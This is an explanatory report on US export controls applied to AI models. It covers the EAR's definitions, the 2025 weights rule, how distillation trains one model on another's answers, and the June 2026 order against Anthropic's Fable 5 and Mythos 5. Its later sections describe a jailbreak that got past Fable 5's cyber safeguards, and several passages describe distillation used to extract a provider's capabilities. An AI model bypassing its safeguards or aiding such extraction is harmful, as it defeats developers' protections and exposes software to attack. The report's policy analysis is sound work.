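# US export controls on access to AI models, and how they differ from bans on training with a model's outputs

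## How US export law works and how a model's answers can train another model

US export controls require a federal license before certain goods, software or technical information may go to certain foreign countries, companies or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian products that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its powers, and the agency's detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2025, US officials and legislators have tried to apply this system to advanced AI models.

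Export law fits AI models awkwardly because people abroad can use a model that never leaves the country. Developers guard a model's weights more closely than any other part of it. These are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run it. Many developers never share the weights and instead offer a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. Customers reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive answers.

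Suppose a software company in Shanghai has an account with a US developer. The company's program sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, which runs the model (engineers call this inference) and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The model's weights stay on the server. What, if anything, has the developer exported?

### The parts of an export control

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, part of ECRA, requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, regardless of who carries them out, and some activities of US persons, wherever they are. The controls on activities can cover only nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Any other control must be based on an item.

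The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limit "item" to commodities, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR covers every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain US technology or derive from it. The EAR does not cover published information or information that does not meet its definition of "technology".

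That last exclusion matters for AI because most of what a language model produces is information. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use'" or upkeep of an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. A restaurant review is not technology, so one written by a US model is not subject to the EAR, but unpublished instructions for making an advanced chip could well be. A working computer program is software and therefore an item itself, even if a model wrote it.

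US export law regulates certain acts involving an item. Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or what it is used for, within a single foreign country.

Knowledge can also pass to a foreigner without any shipment, through what BIS calls a release. This can be "visual or other inspection" that "reveals 'technology' or source code" to a foreign person, or "oral or written exchanges" of the same material. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments. The law treats a release inside the United States as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed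 export. If a German engineer reads controlled chip designs in a Texas laboratory, for example, that is an export to Germany. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-executable form of a program, so it applies to showing the engineer a program's source code in Texas but not to handing over the working program there.

BIS treats passwords the same way. If a technology needs a license, anyone who passes on a decryption key or network access code, knowing that this will release the technology, needs a comparable authorization. A password to the folder that holds a model's weights is an easy case, because it gives access to the weights themselves. An API key only lets its holder send prompts and receive answers, and whether that use can itself count as a release is disputed. The dispute came to a head over a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

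Even a real export usually needs no license. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without one unless the regulations affirmatively state a requirement. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, whether a license is required depends mainly on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry there gives reasons for control, and a chart shows which destinations need a license for which reasons. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

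The recipient or the end use can change that result. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports of items subject to the EAR need a license, which is BIS's authorization for the transaction. For many of these parties, the requirement covers even EAR99 items. Without a license, an exporter also may not knowingly send any item subject to the EAR to a prohibited end use. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when an exporter has deliberately avoided the facts.

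When the model answers the prompt from Shanghai, the weights stay in Virginia, and the customer sees neither them nor the architecture nor the source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, makes this point central. The text of the answer does leave the country. If that text is technology or software, the developer has exported it, though most answers would not need a license. The controls on US persons would also forbid the developer to perform the service without a license, whether or not it exported an item, if the customer were a front for Chinese military intelligence and the developer knew it.

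None of this touches what the Shanghai company may really be after, which is the ability behind the answers.

### How answers become training material

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the student's developer chooses prompts that exercise the skills the student should learn, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers. Ye and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research did this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They collected replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and trained small open models on them, going through the set three times in about 2,400 updates.

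"More likely" has an exact meaning here. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write $x_i$ for a prompt, $y_i$ for the teacher's answer to it, and $q_\theta$ for the student with weights $\theta$. Training on sampled text then means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

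$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

The student's loss on each token of the teacher's answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would have given that token at that point. A student that would have written the same answer has a total loss near zero. The total includes only the tokens of the answers, not the prompts, as in the setup of *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling proprietary models.

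The original technique used more information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the small model learned from the large model's whole set of output probabilities, or "soft targets". For language models, the corresponding loss on one answer is

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p(v\mid x,\, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,\, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,\, y_{<t})}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. This sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences is zero only when student and teacher agree on all the probabilities at every position. In practice developers often mix the two losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula as a weighted sum of a probability-matching term and a text term, with a "temperature" that flattens both models' distributions so that the less likely tokens carry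 more weight.

A customer with ordinary API access can use only the text loss, because the API returns the tokens that the teacher picked without the probabilities behind them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that most frontier models do not expose these probabilities. Even a customer who had them might struggle to use them, because two models that split text into different tokens have no common vocabulary over which to compare probabilities.

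A toy example shows how much this hinders the student. Suppose the prompt describes a pump that loses pressure when it gets hot and asks which part to check first, with only three possible answers, each one token long. The student starts out favoring the wrong answer, and each training step adjusts its scores by the gradient of the loss, with a step size of one.

| Answer | Teacher | Student at the start | After one step on the text "seal" | After one step on the full probabilities |
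|---|---|---|---|---|
| seal | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| valve | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| motor | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A customer who asks once will most likely get "seal". The text loss is then −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and one training step lowers it to 0.59. The text doesn't show how uncertain the teacher is, even though this first step makes it look like the better training signal. If the student kept training on that single answer, its probability for "seal" would approach 100%, while the teacher's is only 70%. One query in ten returns "motor", and a step on that answer would move the student to 0.62 for "motor" and 0.19 for each of the other two answers, further from the teacher than it began.

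More queries fix most of this. Suppose ten of them return "seal" seven times, "valve" twice and "motor" once. The average text loss for the untrained student is 1.175. The lowest loss any student could reach on those ten answers is 0.802, by copying the teacher's probabilities exactly. The difference, 0.373, equals the untrained student's full-probability loss. With enough samples, both methods train toward the same student, but the text method needs more answers. Real developers seldom repeat a prompt ten times, but training over many similar prompts has much the same averaging effect. Withholding probabilities therefore makes copying slower and noisier but does not prevent it.

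How much ability a student model gains in practice is less settled. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o graded answers to held-out chat prompts, and the teacher, GPT-5, scored 51.7. Plain imitation raised a Qwen student with 3 billion weights from 45.8 to 47.5, and a Llama student with 8 billion from 46.9 to 49.7. Across the five students, it closed between a sixth and a little over half of the gap to the teacher. On one set of unfamiliar prompts, all three Qwen students got slightly worse. The gains were modest, but the test left little room for large ones, because the biggest student already scored 50.0 before training on GPT-5's answers.

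The same team then got better results from the same kind of text by training a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They used reinforcement learning to reward the student for answers that scored like the teacher's. The student with 14 billion weights reached 52.1, level with its teacher on this test. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cautions that distillation may not assist reinforcement learning. The discriminator result is evidence against that concern, at least for chat. The memo also cautions that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned, which fits the losses on unfamiliar prompts rather well.

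Imitation also has a weakness on tasks with many steps, because a student that has only seen the teacher succeed has no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a teacher correct the failed attempts of students that operate a web browser. The teacher, which supplied only text, located the first wrong step and rewrote everything from there in the student's own style. On a benchmark of web tasks, students trained on these corrections scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by the comparison methods, which included plain imitation.

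A teacher model can also help train a student model without producing text for it to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors and duplicates from a training set, or to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A grade may be as short as "correct", and anyone drafting a rule about "training on outputs" has to decide whether the rule covers it.

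### Four things a rule can target

Weights are the oldest of the four targets in AI policy. A rule on weights fits the structure of the EAR because a file is identifiable and sending it abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. But such a rule doesn't cover the exchange with Shanghai. US developers have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, and as CNAS points out, distillation gets around that protection because it doesn't require the file.

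A rule can instead target access to the running model. An access ban forbids letting certain people or companies use a hosted model, whatever they do with the answers. It would stop the prompt from Shanghai even if the company only wanted its invoices translated. The legal difficulty is that, unless use of a hosted model counts as an export or release of something, the government needs a power over services, and ECRA's list of activities gives it one only for weapons and the other subjects that Congress named.

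A narrower approach is to control particular answers based on their content. Under the EAR's existing definitions, a reply that explains a controlled manufacturing process could be technology, and the developer could need a license to send it abroad. This would do little against distillation, however, since a hundred thousand worked solutions to school algebra problems may be good training material without containing anything on the Commerce Control List.

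The last target is the use of answers in training. A training-use ban forbids using a model's outputs to build or improve another model, however the outputs were obtained. The closest equivalent in the EAR is the end-use control. If the Shanghai company bought answers to run a help desk and later trained a model on them, it would have changed their end use within China, which BIS calls an in-country transfer. But the EAR would cover that change only if the answers were subject to the EAR, and most answers are not. A general ban on training use would probably need new authority from Congress.

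It would also need a way to exempt ordinary business. The CNAS report's examples include Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company that distilled its own premium model into smaller ones, and OpenAI, which sells tools that let customers train custom versions of its models. IAPS distinguishes an attack by the intent to extract abilities in breach of the provider's terms of service. On that view, the distinction depends largely on whether the provider gave permission, since the mathematics is the same in both cases.

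An access ban and a training-use ban also apply at different times and to different parties. An access ban takes effect before the query and binds the provider, typically a US company that can refuse an account. A developer that serves its own model can see the prompts, the account and payment details, the network address and the pattern of requests over time, although customers in the distillation campaigns reported in 2026 took steps to disguise all of these. A training-use ban concerns what the recipient does with the answers afterwards, often abroad and on machines that no US provider can inspect. When the answers arrive, the same file could become a help-desk archive or a training set. Unlike an access ban, a training-use ban still applies when the student model's developer never queried the original model and bought the answers from someone who had.

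## The 2025 control on model weights and what it left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. BIS deliberately did not restrict foreign customers' use of hosted models.

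### Which weights the rule covers

The new entry on the list, 4E091, covers the "parameters" of an AI model that took $10^{26}$ or more operations to train. Parameters are any values that the model learns in training, and operations are the individual calculations. The count includes later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, if the model uses all its weights on every token. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

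BIS used computing power as a proxy for a model's ability because models generally improve with more computing power, and the agency promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold just above the models that existed at the time. Weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

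The entry does not cover published weights, however much computing was used to train them. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study the safety of open models, for example, and small companies had built translation tools on them. The EAR already exclude published information, so a developer that needed a license to send weights to one company in Brazil could have posted the same weights online for everyone without one. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, says the rule would not "in any way inhibit" publication.

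Open models also affect which closed models are controlled. A closed model falls outside 4E091 if its developer trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If that number rose to $4 \times 10^{26}$, a closed model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal such a model when a stronger one was free to download.

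Developers can also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training doesn't exceed $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25 percent of the benchmark figure, whichever is higher. With the benchmark figure at $4 \times 10^{26}$, the limit would be $10^{26}$ operations, the same as the original threshold for a whole model.

### Who could receive them

The rule requires a license for every destination, with exceptions that depend mainly on where the recipient has its headquarters. The exceptions favor companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A German company could receive controlled weights in Munich, or at a data center in Brazil, without a license if the facility met BIS's security requirements. It could not use the exception in Macau or in countries under a US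 arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China and Russia.

An Indian company would need a license even for its Munich office, and BIS would presume that it should deny the application. In the preamble, BIS wrote at one point that it would apply this presumption to every application for weights. But the regulation itself limits the presumption to end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, outside the favored group, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents.

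The deemed-export rule would have required licenses for many foreign staff in US laboratories, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the favored countries. An Indian engineer on a US developer's permanent staff could therefore work with the weights, but an Indian company could not receive them.

The rule also covers some weights produced abroad. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips made with US technology. It therefore extended the existing foreign direct product rule, under which certain goods from a foreign factory are subject to the EAR because the factory depends on US technology. The extension treats a data center as the factory and its chips as the machinery. If a French company trained a model above the threshold on controlled chips in France, the unpublished weights would be subject to the EAR, and the company would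 need a US license to send them to an Indian customer. Doing some later training on other chips would not remove that requirement.

The rule for foreign-made weights covers only their export, reexport or in-country transfer. A Chinese company that trained a model in China and ran it there would have done none of these, though it might well have broken the separate controls on chips.

### Why customers of hosted models fall outside it

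The prompt from Shanghai doesn't transfer anything that 4E091 covers, because the weights stay in Virginia. If the provider wanted to serve South American customers from a data center in Brazil, it would have to send the weights there, and the rule would cover that transfer but not the customers' prompts or the answers to them.

In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that people around the world would keep their access to even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It also argued that APIs let users everywhere benefit from a model while the limits on weights reduced the danger. This was consistent with BIS's older view that cloud computing is a service and not in itself an export. However, existing rules on weapons work and military intelligence still applied.

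BIS mentioned APIs a third time in its guidelines for foreign data centers that it had approved to receive large numbers of chips. According to AGORA's copy, API access and inference "are not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if the United States put equivalent limits on computers at home. BIS evidently saw that a government could restrict access, but it did not want to impose limits on data centers abroad that those in the United States did not face.

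BIS was more concerned about cloud companies that train models for others. If a company trains a controlled model for an Indian customer, the customer may want to export the weights, so BIS advised such companies to ask about export plans and make sure someone applied for a license.

BIS's explanation of the weights control does not mention distillation or synthetic data (training examples written by a model). The closest provision is a security requirement for facilities that hold controlled weights. Operators must limit how fast information can leave through any interface to the model. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface must be a narrow API, such as one for inference, and the operator must secure it against "model extraction attacks". BIS does not define that term in the guidelines. Security researchers also use it for copying a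 model's behavior through queries, so the requirement might cover some distillation. But it applies to the facility's operator and creates no license requirement for customers.

The six-month test would do little to prevent distillation. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so moving them in six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second. At that speed, the 200,000 answers in the Microsoft Research experiment would take about 53 minutes to transfer, assuming 2,000 characters per answer, or about 400 megabytes in total.

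### The case for controlling weights

The main argument for controlling weights is that a provider can close a dangerous customer's account but can't recall weights that someone has already obtained. BIS warned that a terrorist organization with a model's weights could have "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model. Ordinary computers can copy weights, so a single leak could spread them widely. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that developers build into hosted models to stop them from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

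Weights are also practical to regulate. A company knows when it is sending them, and the government can tell the recipient how to guard them. BIS's security requirements called for dedicated storage devices, background checks on staff, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Nobody could guard the answers to millions of customers' questions this way. BIS also wanted people abroad to have the benefits of advanced models, in drug research and climate modeling for example, and to get them from US companies.

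Users can get much of a model's ability through its answers, without its weights. BIS wrote that hostile governments without the weights would be "unable to use the model" for threatening activities, but customers of a hosted model use it without having them. In that case, protection depends on the developer's safeguards and account checks. The White House fact sheet described the policy's aim as constraining countries of concern "from accessing advanced AI systems", but the weights control was much narrower than that.

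BIS also argued that such countries could not train weights of their own without thousands of advanced chips. That is reasonable for a frontier model built from scratch, but distillation can start from a published model and needs far less computing power. In the Microsoft Research experiment, training the student with 14 billion weights on three passes through the set would have taken about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming each prompt and answer together came to 1,000 tokens. The rule's smallest allowance for further training of a published model is 400,000 times larger.

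A developer could also distill a US model's answers into a very large student model. If it did so abroad on controlled chips and kept the weights private, the weights might fall under 4E091, and moving them across a border would then require a license. That requirement would arise from the chips and the amount of computing used, so it would apply even if the student had not been trained on a US model's answers.

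A control on weights is still useful despite this objection. The modest gains from plain imitation in the Microsoft Research experiment were on a chat test, not on the weapons or hacking tasks that worried BIS. Someone who steals the weights also gets the entire model at once, without having to train anything. The objection gets stronger as distilled models come closer to matching their teachers on difficult work, because controlling the weights then protects less.

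### Whether the rule is still in force

BIS never enforced the weights control. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but in a May 13 press release the Commerce Department called the AI Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said that officials had instructions not to enforce the rule and that a replacement would follow. It also announced new guidance, including some on chips used for training AI.

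Many people mistook the press release for a repeal, and AGORA labels the rule "defunct". Commerce added to the confusion by publishing two versions of the release, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

The best account of the rule's legal status is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 12 opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that it had only started the rescission process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was finished. GAO knew of no formal steps toward rescission beyond the announcement.

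GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress and the head of GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce argued that it had merely explained how it would use its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed because the policy applied to every exporter and in practice lifted the license requirements.

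The opinion did not restart enforcement. According to Pillsbury, a law firm that advised exporters on the decision, BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. The firm warned that some risk remained, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that sent controlled weights to India without a license in 2026 could cite the press release in its defense, but a later administration might not accept that.

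There is less evidence of the rule's status after May. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed the rule's instructions for chip exporters when it last checked for updates on August 26, 2026. This suggests the rule was still in effect in late summer. If BIS completes the rescission, Pillsbury expects the regulations could return to their earlier text, which had no separate entry for model weights.

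## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were hosted models, so customers had never received the weights. In January 2025, BIS had written that its rule on model weights put no new restrictions on this kind of access. The June order, which lasted 18 days, did restrict it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

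### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 is the same underlying model, only its safeguards prevented customers from using that ability.

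Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. An administration official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

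The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including US citizens, although the letter did not require that. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to sort its users.

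On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the order. The government may have been willing to lift the requirement first for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, because it knew who would be using it.

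Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

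### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes mostly from remarks by officials. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

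Anthropic responded within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they all produced the same demonstration.

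Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, and outsiders with the Amazon report could check it. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large business at stake. The company also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers rated highly the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The withdrawal doesn't show how serious the hole was, because the government could have lifted the order either after Anthropic fixed a serious hole or after officials realized that the hole was minor.

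Part of the disagreement is about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong answer under the first approach but matters much less under the second, because Fable 5 had Mythos-level hacking ability behind its safeguards and one successful jailbreak might lead to others. Hoefer's argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That is truer of weights than of a hosted model, which the developer can shut off, as Anthropic did worldwide within hours. However, a shutdown can't take back a vulnerability that a hacker has already found.

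Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic says the government never raised this. The original letter gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard to know whether distillation played any part in the decision.

### What the letter covers

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the letter's main sentence, which requires a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter names the two models and sets no threshold of computing power or ability, so a rival with an equally capable model could go on serving foreign customers.

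"Foreign person" has its usual EAR meaning, which excludes green-card holders. Anthropic wrote that the order covered "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech would include them.

The letter also uses the EAR's terms. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it applies to "sending or taking" the model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreigner. If "the model" meant only the weights, Anthropic could have complied by keeping them in the United States and away from foreign staff, without affecting its customers. But the June 26 letter shows that Commerce treated access to a model as an export. In that letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick decided that safeguards were good enough for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and therefore dropped the license requirement for exports to them.

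Calling the model itself a controlled item was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), technology in the EAR's sense always relates to some other item, which the letter never identifies. The EAR's definition of technology has contained the word "models" since at least 1996, when nobody had AI of this kind in mind.

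Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the ECRA provision on "emerging and foundational technologies". It requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and it allows interim controls such as informing a company that it needs a license. Under subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads a standing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify such technology, and the process must include public notice and comment.

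The power to impose interim controls therefore lets Commerce act quickly once a technology has gone through that process, but the text does not obviously let it skip the process. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Kessler said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from license applications. His answer explains how BIS issues letters, but not how the two models came to be "identified" technology. The statute also covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it doesn't help Commerce show that access is one of them.

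The other authority is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the agency require a license for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. Russia's GRU is among the services it names. The rule also covers military-intelligence end uses, which it defines narrowly as work such as producing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items for those services.

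A hospital in Toronto is not a foreign military intelligence agency. Commerce could reply that the rule also covers the risk of diversion, and that a customer in a friendly country might pass its access on to a hostile intelligence service. This is a fair argument for controlling resellers, or countries where diversion is common. To support the whole letter, however, BIS would have to find that every foreign person poses an unacceptable risk, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

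Under the rule, BIS must also presume that it should deny any license application. That presumption makes sense when the likely recipient is a hostile spy agency, but under Lutnick's letter it would also have applied to a British bank that wanted to use Fable 5 to check its own software.

Commerce had a stronger legal basis for denying access to customers covered by the military-intelligence rule. ECRA's controls on US persons already barred Anthropic from knowingly serving them, so the government needed to claim that access is an export mainly to cover everyone else.

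BIS could instead have added a new entry to the Commerce Control List. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the 2025 entry for model weights as unavailable because BIS had rescinded it, although GAO had found a month earlier that the rule was still legally in effect. In any case, that entry covers only weights. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category, 0Y521, under which BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and apply the same criteria to every developer.

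### Is access an export?

Mayer Brown notes that the letter appears to rest on the assumption that BIS already has power over remote access. BIS's own guidance on cloud computing suggests that the agency lacks this power.

In a January 2009 opinion, BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider sent controlled software to the customer for connecting to the service, that would be an export, and the provider still could not knowingly help anyone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, because the service itself was not subject to the EAR. Anthropic had no nationality check in June 2026, which was consistent with that advice.

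A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign IT staff at cloud companies, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. According to Export Law Blog, BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' data and so cannot be a deemed exporter. That reasoning offers little help to Anthropic's foreign engineers, since the weights they work with belong to Anthropic.

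BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the case closest to a hosted model, an online store whose customers used complete applications on the provider's server without downloading them. The foreign user sends data to a US server, which processes it and sends back the result, and BIS did not consider this an export of software. It applied the same reasoning to foreign government users of certain encryption software, so they needed no license either. Claude handles a prompt in much the same way, processing it on a server and sending back an answer. Rozenshtein writes more generally that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of US software as a service.

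Commerce could still try to distinguish these opinions. Each answers one company's question, and BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts may lead to different obligations. The customers in 2009 ran their own data on rented computers, and the provider could not see which application they were running. Anthropic supplies the skill itself, which makes its service more like a consultant than a rented computer. But the store in the 2014 opinion also supplied the software that did the work, and BIS still found no export of the software. Commerce could make better use of that opinion's remark that "there may be export of technology in this context". With an AI model, the exported technology would most obviously be the answer, which would justify controlling some answers but hardly the whole model.

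The strongest text against Commerce's position is a 2016 BIS rule that revised the definitions of "export" and "release". In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal anything. When two commenters asked whether the EAR cover services, BIS replied that the regulations "do not control services as such", apart from restrictions on helping with certain weapons and on servicing an item involved in a violation.

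A release has to reveal technology or source code, and someone can use a program every day without finding out how it works. So a Fable 5 customer's use of the model is not necessarily a release, even though the customer's access is more than theoretical.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which also makes the order harder to justify for foreigners inside the United States. The exclusion applies even though an engineer who receives a working program could take it apart and recover some of the source code. A Fable 5 customer in Texas receives less than that, because the program stays on the server. This argument is weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Their case depends on Anthropic not having sent them the model in any form.

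The best argument for Commerce's position is that distillation makes access equivalent to release. If export law exists to keep a model's abilities out of certain hands, it seems odd for it to cover a stolen file but not a copy made by training on the model's outputs. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the problem as "access to capability rather than possession of technology" and says officials increasingly see such access as a strategic transfer in itself. Anthropic has also made the factual part of this argument, warning that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had extracted abilities from its models through systematic querying.

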